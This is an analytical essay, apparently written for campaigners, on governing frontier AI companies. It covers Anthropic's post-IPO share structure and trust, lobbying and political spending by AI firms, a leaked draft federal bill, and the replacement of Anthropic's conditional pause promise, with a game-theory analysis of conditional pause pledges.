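Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. For the listing, the company created a Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's seven founders control the share through a company called Founder LLC and decide by majority how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can decide an ordinary shareholder vote.

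Some reports credit the trust with choosing four of the seven directors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* shows why the fourth seat is different:

| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| One | The trust nominates a director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |

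Anthropic expects its founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore makes it legal for a founder to help limit that power.

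If the trust wanted to delay a model and the founders did not, each side could fill its three seats with people who agreed with it. The outcome would then depend on the seventh director, whom neither side could choose alone.

Fried said in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company". That seems right as long as the founders and the trust agree. The lost certainty over one seat matters only in a serious dispute, which is the situation the trust exists to handle.

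In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, Zvi concludes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees get votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but regards it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

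After most of the founders leave and their special share expires, the board will split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. That would make a hostile takeover slower and harder, and would also slow ordinary shareholders' efforts to replace directors who had neglected safety.

#### Shareholder proposals

Campaigners sometimes buy shares in a listed company to put a proposal to its annual meeting. They can now buy Anthropic's shares, but the founders' 50.1% of the votes also applies to shareholder proposals, so a proposal the founders opposed would get at most 49.9% and fail. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that the founders also own some of the ordinary Class A shares that make up that 49.9%, so outsiders have even less. Issuing more shares won't dilute the founders' majority.

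A campaign could still use a proposal to question managers publicly and find out how many outside shareholders agree with it, but it should not expect the proposal to force Anthropic to act. Glenn Davis, who heads a group representing pension funds, told The New York Times that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

The listing required Anthropic to describe its share classes and the trust's voting rights in a prospectus, which answers part of AI Lab Watch's complaint. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects Anthropic to disclose much more in response to investors' questions, and thinks this could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in the company's structure.

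Investors don't seem to have considered the trust a serious threat to their returns. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few asked about governance. The shares sold at $83, above the planned range, and closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors may have believed the trust would rarely cost them anything, or they may have expected such fast growth that they didn't mind.

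### Developers without a guardian

Most developers have nothing comparable. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati founded their own companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither set up a body that could overrule investors. Elon Musk has dominant voting control of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The Straits Times reports that shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. Meta resisted, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. A safety body with a veto might have acted earlier, though its members could equally have deferred to managers. At companies without such a body, a campaigner who wants to stop a launch has to persuade managers or a government, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have at least one more group to appeal to, whose members have a stated duty to listen.

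### The arguments for and against

A governance structure can deal with dangers that no campaign foresaw. It can also remain in place after a chief executive leaves or changes his mind. And it may be harder for a company to undo than an ordinary promise. Google deleted its weapons pledge by editing a web page, whereas OpenAI would have to go back to the attorneys general to change the terms it agreed with them.

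The main objection is that outsiders can easily confirm that a safety body exists but can rarely observe its work. A committee that approves every launch may be satisfied, timid or badly informed, and the public record looks the same in each case. This leaves room for decoupling, in which a company adopts a formal structure without changing its practice. The people bound by a structure can also often amend it, as Anthropic's founders did in the months before the listing. Even a body that works well delays decisions. Fried warned that getting the trust's agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, although a campaigner who wants slower development might count that as a benefit.

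Fried's more fundamental objection is that guardians who act boldly can defeat their own purpose. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by American states followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the board had tried to prevent.

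Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman is still in charge and the directors who worried about safety are gone. He and Reiter prefer Anthropic's trust because investors had a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of stockholders terminate the trust. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they predict that this will deter the trustees from "doing too much".

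For campaigners, that is also the problem with the kill switch. Investors would be most likely to use it when a safety decision was expensive, so the trust would be weakest when its judgment mattered most. But removing the switch may achieve less than campaigners hope. OpenAI's investors had no such switch in 2023 and still got the board's decision reversed in five days.

### Do these structures change what companies do?

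By Gioino's count, only three companies have ever given mission guardians the power to override investors in a for-profit business. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI each had one dramatic failure, and Anthropic's trust has yet to face a comparable test. Three cases are too few to establish how often such bodies succeed. They are also biased towards failure, because the news is more likely to cover a public rupture than a launch that managers quietly postponed.

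Public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone is probably a weak constraint. Anthropic thought it insufficient because it permits directors to consider the public interest without making them accountable to the public. The status could matter in a takeover, and Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public interest as well. Listed PBCs, which include an eyewear company and an insurer, are limited evidence of whether directors actually do this. All are far smaller than Anthropic, and none faces a similar conflict between profit and public danger.

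Ordinary companies have had independent directors for decades, but mainly to protect shareholders from managers. Even if research showed that they did this well, it wouldn't follow that they would protect the public from managers and shareholders together.

### What to ask for beyond a body's existence

If a campaign demands only "an independent safety board", a company can comply by appointing three people who are unlikely to object and sending them a report twice a year. A better demand would start with the body's powers, requiring the company to publish one document that answers the five tests, including how many votes it takes to overrule or abolish the body and who holds those votes. Anyone could check that the company had done so. The company would give up little, but it could no longer imply that the body has more power than it does.

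Companies should give notice of amendments before they take effect. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect, which may give outsiders no warning. A campaign could ask for 90 days' notice of any change to the trust's powers and a public statement from the trustees on whether they agree. It could ask OpenAI to publish, on the same day, any request it makes to alter its agreement with the attorneys general. Requiring the safety body's consent to a change would be a much stronger constraint, so a company would resist it.

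The company should also publish a yearly record of how many matters managers referred to the body, how many it approved, changed or blocked, and how often anyone overruled it. The number referred matters as much as the number blocked, because without it readers couldn't tell a committee that reviewed 40 launches and blocked none from one that never saw any. Anthropic's first entry could state whether managers have ever asked the trust to approve a risk report that relied on rivals' behaviour. Companies may need to keep the details confidential for a year or so, but they should still publish the totals.

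A campaign that also wants effective power should ask for smaller powers that a body could realistically use. It might ask for a safety body that can delay a release for 30 days and publish its reasons, with a budget that managers can't cut in the same year. In 2023, OpenAI's directors could remove the chief executive, but they had only days to win over hundreds of employees. A safety body with a month to explain itself in public would have a better chance of keeping the staff on its side.

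## Demands that lobbying match stated safety positions

A safety board can restrain its own company but has little say over industry-wide rules, which companies try to shape through lobbying. Campaigners therefore also ask for lobbying alignment, which means that a company's contacts with officials, its trade associations, its political donations and the drafts it circulates in private support, or at least do not oppose, the rules it endorses in public.

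A demand that lobbying match stated safety positions requires only consistency. A company that openly opposes all regulation already meets it, and a company whose lobbying contradicts its promises can meet it by promising less. The demand is most useful against companies that earn credit by calling for regulation, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

### What outsiders can check

Companies that lobby Congress file quarterly reports on their spending and the issues and bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to report which side they took. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), but the total doesn't show whether the company was asking for stronger or weaker rules.

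Letters and testimony show a company's positions if they are published. A company can hide its position by praising a bill while a trade association it funds lobbies against it. Political committees can obscure both the money and its purpose. Leading the Future, the largest committee network funded by AI investors, planned adverts on subjects such as immigration that might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

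Climate campaigners have dealt with the same problem for longer. InfluenceMap, a London research group, divides climate policy into separate questions, such as whether a company supports carbon taxes, and looks for evidence on each in company reports, executives' statements, press coverage and submissions to governments. Its analysts score each piece of evidence from +2 for strong support to −2 for opposition, then weight the scores and combine them into a percentage. They score the company's trade associations separately and combine the two results into a grade from A+ to F. They also measure how actively the company lobbies, so that readers don't mistake silence for support.

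Much of this would work for AI, especially the separate score for trade associations. The benchmark is harder to transfer, because InfluenceMap can compare a company's position with what climate scientists say is necessary to meet an agreed temperature goal, and AI policy has no equivalent. A campaign could instead use the company's own published position as the benchmark. The campaign may not need grades either, since there have been few enough important AI bills to report on each one.

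### Positions on state and federal law

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes, was an early test. OpenAI opposed it in a letter that August, arguing that Congress should set such rules and that a state law could drive talent away. Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders replied that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it. Google and Meta also objected, while Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July and, after legislators made many of them, told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

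A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill's successor, SB 53, KQED reported. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Anthropic's support probably involved little sacrifice, since SB 53 mostly required what the company already did.

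Anthropic's stand on federal pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, is better evidence. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company irritated White House officials in 2025 by urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Other technology leaders backed the moratorium on state regulation. The Senate left it out of the final bill on July 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

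Tokmakov (2026) argued in *The State AI Law War* that by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying for opposite kinds of state laws. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* that Anthropic praised a safety bill in Massachusetts that OpenAI objected to. OpenAI told lawmakers to consider a requirement like one in an Illinois bill.

### Political money

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to back candidates friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. The group is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate to candidates. The table separates company contributions from individual ones.

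| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Usable in elections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm | Personal and corporate | Leading the Future | $50 million combined | Yes |
| Meta | Corporate | Four super PACs | $65 million, of which $25 million came back | Yes |
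| Anthropic | Corporate | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million | No |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Personal | Public First, a super PAC | $1 million | Yes |

The figures for Leading the Future's donors come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The network's total is less clear. The Los Angeles Times described $125 million as planned spending, whereas Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* treats the same sum as money already given. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) put the main committee's receipts at nearly $76 million by midyear.

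OpenAI says that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, has no employee-funded committee and will be open about any change. It describes the Brockmans' gift as personal. Readers can easily miss the distinction between company and personal giving in broader totals, such as the $180 million that Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) attributes to AI developers and prominent individuals together.

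The gift is still in tension with OpenAI's public position. Brockman signed the White House accord, which promised outside auditors, while Leading the Future opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". He has written that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and the group's spokesman says it wants a strong national framework. Brockman later backed out of giving another $25 million because the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). But it would be unfair to treat every employee's donation as company policy. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to three candidates, including Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Leading the Future wanted to defeat.

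Bores, who had written an AI safety bill, lost his congressional primary. Leading the Future and its rival network, Public First, spent $21.3 million for and against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

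Meta set up its committees because it was worried about a patchwork of state laws, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Two of the committees returned $25 million over the summer of 2026. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reported that the company called the refunds "adjustments" and would not elaborate.

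When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February 2026, it explained that "vast resources" were going to groups that opposed AI safeguards. When it announced a second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. That restriction has limited effect. Public First Action has ties to two super PACs, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic's money for public education may also free other donors' money for campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted that Amodei's own donation had no such restriction.

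### The draft bill that leaked

One of Public First Action's aims is to oppose pre-emption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, and it included pre-emption.

Anthropic had published its position four months earlier. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should override state law only with a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises the draft, which makes a comparison possible:

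| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Override it only under a rigorous federal regime, and narrowly | Override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Evaluators | Explore licensing; no financial interest in the developer | Register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| When the government may block a model | Several options, including one for a significant risk of catastrophe | Only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
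| Who decides | Possibly a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Requiring a judge is consistent with the framework, and the state rules that the draft would override are roughly the kinds the framework mentioned. But the draft did not meet the framework's condition for overriding them. It took a weak option for blocking models and left out licensing, so it fell short of the strongest measures Anthropic had proposed. Bores was right to conclude that, by Anthropic's own June standard, the draft should not have overridden state law at all. However, the framework was only a set of recommendations, and Anthropic had not promised to lobby for every part of it.

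Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects experts' conflicting reactions to the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. Bullock also said, in defence of the draft's weak emergency powers, that a president could abuse stronger ones against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*.

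Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days, and Zvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, that the damage threshold came from California law, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level. He promised to "update our discussion language on preemption" and make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

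Amodei went further in his November 30 essay. As Zvi quotes him, he said a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go beyond it "in most areas". That is closer to the June position, but campaigners would need to see the revised bill to know which areas he meant.

### Opposing a bad bill

A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill because it is badly drafted. If companies couldn't do this, they would have to support any bill labeled as safety legislation, and legislators would lose useful technical criticism. Outsiders also often can't tell why a company opposes a bill. For example, Newsquawk relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic held up a bipartisan Senate bill on advanced AI. Anthropic might have been asking for a stronger bill or a weaker one.

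A campaign can ask the company to publish the amendments it wants and the version of a bill it would support. Anthropic came close to doing this on SB 1047, when it set out its objections in a public letter and then softened its position after the bill was amended. OpenAI did part of this in Massachusetts by pointing to the Illinois model. OpenAI's argument against SB 1047, that it preferred federal law, is much harder to test because a company can use it to oppose every state bill until Congress acts.

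The test can't show that the amendments are good. A company could ask for changes that remove the bill's main provisions, or support only a version it knows can't pass. But critics could then argue about the text, and the company would have to say before the vote whether it supports the bill as it stands.

### A workable demand

With illustrative numbers, a demand to Anthropic might read:

> By March 31, 2027, Anthropic will publish a list of every AI safety bill on which it has lobbied since January 2026. For each bill, it will state whether it supports the current text, which amendments it wants and which version it would support. It will add new positions within 14 days of giving them to any legislator or official. Within 14 days of sharing a draft bill with a legislative office, it will publish the draft and list every difference from its published policy framework. It will name each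 trade association it belongs to and how much it pays, and will publicly disagree within 30 days if an association lobbies against its position. It will disclose every political donation by the company within 30 days, and will ask its senior executives to let it list their personal gifts of more than $100,000 to groups that campaign on AI. For each group on the list, it will state where it disagrees with the group on pending bills. Every January, an outside reviewer with no other business with Anthropic will compare these disclosures with lobbying and election records and publish the results. A missing or late entry breaks this commitment. Anthropic will give 90 days' notice of any change to it.

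The reviewer could check the donations and bill numbers against public records. Private drafts are harder to check, but an office that received one could report that it was missing from the list. Anthropic could still avoid the rule by describing its ideas in a meeting and letting an aide write them down. The term on executives relies on their consent because California law limits employers' control over their staff's politics.

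Anthropic would object most to publishing drafts, since Cimino defended circulating this one as a way to get early feedback. Fourteen days leaves some time for such feedback. Legislators might also be less willing to discuss a compromise if they knew the text would soon be public.

Under these terms, voters and state legislators would have seen Anthropic's October draft within two weeks of the first office receiving it. Anthropic would have had to list the missing licensing requirement and the narrower grounds for blocking a model, so critics could have asked immediately why it was offering pre-emption anyway. Cimino addressed that question only after the leak. The terms would reveal less about Brockman's $25 million gift, which election filings already show. But if he let OpenAI list it, the company would have to state where it disagreed with Leading the Future on pending bills.

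## Demands to pause development under stated conditions

A demand to pause concerns the training of more powerful models. A company can meet other demands, such as publishing its lobbying positions, admitting testers and strengthening its board, while still training those models as fast as it can. Campaigners use "pause" for at least four different demands, so a company that accepts the mildest can say it has paused without doing anything that supporters of the strictest would call a pause.

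| Demand | Trigger | What stops | Who judges | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | None; the company should already have stopped | Training above a set level, such as GPT-4 in the March 2023 open letter | The 2023 letter named nobody | A date (at least six months, in that letter) |
| Stop at a capability without safeguards | A model reaches a threshold before its protections are ready | Training and release of such models | The company, in Anthropic's 2023 policy | The protections are ready |
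| Stop if rivals stop | Every other developer credibly stops | All frontier development | Independent auditors, in Stop the AI Race's version | Unstated, but presumably a rival restarting |
| Delay each step | The company finishes a step, such as training a model | The next step, such as using the model in research | Anyone who can see the company's records | A fixed number of days passes |

A fixed delay leaves the least to argue about, because whoever judges compliance needs only a start date and a list of the models it covers. It is also the least demanding option, since the other demands could stop a company for years. But each of those depends on someone making a judgment under pressure.

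### Anthropic's if-then promise

In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have specified safeguards in place once a model reaches a given capability, or else to stop. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

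Anthropic's policy matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, needed the stricter ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a capability level before the required safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them later.

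Anthropic's promise always allowed exceptions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to try seriously to persuade the US government to regulate. These exceptions made the promise much closer to "stop if rivals stop" than many readers realised.

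The policy did change what Anthropic built. The company says the policy spurred it to develop filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But it also says it could do this at a reasonable cost. Anthropic therefore kept its promise when doing so was fairly affordable, which doesn't show what it would have done if the safeguards had been expensive or impossible.

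### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, without the promise to pause.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that it had been hard to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the next safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard,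 meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. The company considered doing this but decided it would defeat the policy's purpose.

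#### What took the promise's place

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments still include at least the ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical and biological weapons. It has moved protection against theft by states to its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

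Anthropic's commitments depend partly on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that a rival has more effective safeguards, it promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. But it will adopt the stronger industry-wide measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards than under the old policy, which started from strict ones that it could relax if rivals fell short.

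Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in February the company gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It declared the goal complete on October 6 and took it off the roadmap on October 19. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but the goal had a deadline and a pass mark, which ASL-4 never had.

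The other main addition is a risk report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it chose to go ahead. Outside review is required only if the report both concerns a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar, and has a public version that Anthropic considers significantly redacted.

#### The assessments

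Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund gave their own views, not GovAI's, in a post on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Their first reaction to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause was negative. They argued that a company that had promised to stop would attract scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, if it released a model without the promised safeguards. A real pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubted that a risk report admitting to unacceptable danger would have the same effect.

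They grew more positive on a closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it honestly withdraw its promise rather than use the footnote to avoid keeping it. They also valued the new reports, especially those on models that only Anthropic's staff use. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the added openness, and they thought Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

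Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Some also dispute the company's account of how weak the promise had been. Zvi objects to the policy's underlying strategy of leading the industry by example. In his reply to Amodei's November essay, he calls the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company speeds up the race while trying to improve safety.

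Williams and Freund are right that a promise Anthropic would not keep is worth little. But they compare only three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it. Anthropic could also have replaced it with a smaller promise, such as a 30-day halt after crossing any threshold while outsiders reviewed its safeguards. A company may be able to promise a halt of that length even if it can't promise to stop for years.

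#### A threshold met without a pause

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The new policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything at this point, but it does commit the company to pursue goals on its roadmap, such as keeping central records of critical development work and searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

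METR had unusually good access to Anthropic but could not settle when the company had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought it plausible that they had already met the threshold. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been met. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, later thought the company had crossed it. Under an if-then demand, a difference of 0.03 could decide whether a company has to halt work worth billions.

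### Breach and withdrawal

On the public record, Anthropic withdrew its pause promise without first breaching it. It announced the change, gave reasons and made the change before declaring that any model needed the higher safeguards. If the old promise had still been in force in November, Anthropic would have had to apply those safeguards, pause or invoke the escape clause. Continuing without doing any of these would have breached the old promise, but it complies with the new text.

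The distinction is less clear when the company does its own measuring. If Anthropic wrongly decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for AI research, it may have failed to do something its own policy required, and no outsider could have proved it.

If an outside party judged whether a model had reached the thresholds, the developer would find it harder to break its promise secretly. The promise also needs limits on amendment to guard against the developer openly withdrawing it. These could include the 90 days' notice in the redrafted Seoul demand, or a rule that no change applies to a model whose training has begun. Neither limit would have permanently prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its promise.

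### Stop the AI Race's one-sentence demand

Stop The AI Race asks that "every major AI lab CEO publicly commits to a conditional global pause". The organisers put this demand to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in September 2025, and to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with a march on March 21, 2026. The public sign-up page listed 38 people, compared with the organiser's forecast of about 140, but it also linked to an anonymous page. Neither figure is a count of actual attendance. The group marched again in July.

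The chief executives have expressed more support for a pause than they have committed to. According to the group, Hassabis was open to the idea but called international coordination a key bottleneck. The group also reports that Dario Amodei told an audience at Davos he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible.

Anthropic later came closer to what the marchers wanted. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, describes a June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, a promise it says "never has to be kept". At Davos, according to the campaign, Amodei's only obstacle to a pause had been a lack of coordination. In his November essay, he also objected to the pause itself, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down.

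Sam Altman has not endorsed this limit, but he wrote on November 30 that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and it urged every frontier developer to make the same commitment. It did not specify the level at which it would stop or who would decide.

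### The conditional promise as a game

A simple game shows what a conditional promise can achieve. Two equally matched developers, A and B, each choose to pause or race. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Developers A and B would both be better off if they both paused than if they both raced. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race. Anthropic made roughly this argument when it dropped its promise, saying that a developer that stops alone falls behind and loses influence.

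Now suppose each company can sign a promise that takes effect only if the other signs too. Suppose also that signing lowers a company's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because it worries investors, and that both companies keep their word.

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 2.9, 2.9 | 1.9, 2 |
| A refuses | 2, 1.9 | 2, 2 |

Neither company can now end up pausing alone. A prefers to sign if B will sign and to refuse if B will refuse, which makes this a coordination problem. If *q* is the chance that B signs, A expects 1.9 + *q* from signing and 2 from refusing, so it should sign whenever *q* is above 0.1. Public statements matter because each one raises the other company's estimate of the chance that the speaker will sign. This is the strongest argument for the marchers' demand, even though a chief executive can meet it just by making a one-sentence statement.

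The promise fails if a company can cheat. Suppose A signs but secretly keeps training. If B doesn't notice, A gets 4. If B does, it resumes training too and both get 2. With a chance *d* of detection, A's expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 2*d*, leaving out what it already gave up by signing. That is more than the 3 from an honest pause whenever *d* is below one half, so without good verification the companies return to the original race.

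It also fails if one company expects to win. If A values both companies racing at 3.5 because it is ahead, it will prefer that to a joint pause worth 3. A might still sign if it was sure that B would refuse and it valued the praise at more than 0.1, so its signature alone wouldn't show whether it wanted a pause.

Adding more companies makes the condition harder to meet. Stop the AI Race's condition requires every other lab in the world to stop. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of stopping, all ten would stop only about 35% of the time. A campaign could improve the odds by naming only the few developers whose progress sets the pace, but each of them would then worry about the developers left out.

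### What "credibly" would require

Stop the AI Race wants each lab to stop "credibly", and independent auditors to verify that it has. The auditors would first have to agree with the labs on what counts as frontier development. They would then need to know which chips each lab controls, what those chips are running, and which models the lab has internally.

Product launches would be a poor measure of whether a company has paused development. When METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, it found three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company could release nothing and appear to have paused while its internal models kept improving.

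The evidence might also help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but feared giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Showing that training has stopped should reveal less than explaining why it is speeding up. An auditor could tell rivals only whether training has stopped and keep the records confidential.

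More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require. The letter does not ask for a pause. It does not bind the signatories' employers, but it makes it harder for a company to claim that only outsiders want this work done.

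#### Pausing together and antitrust law

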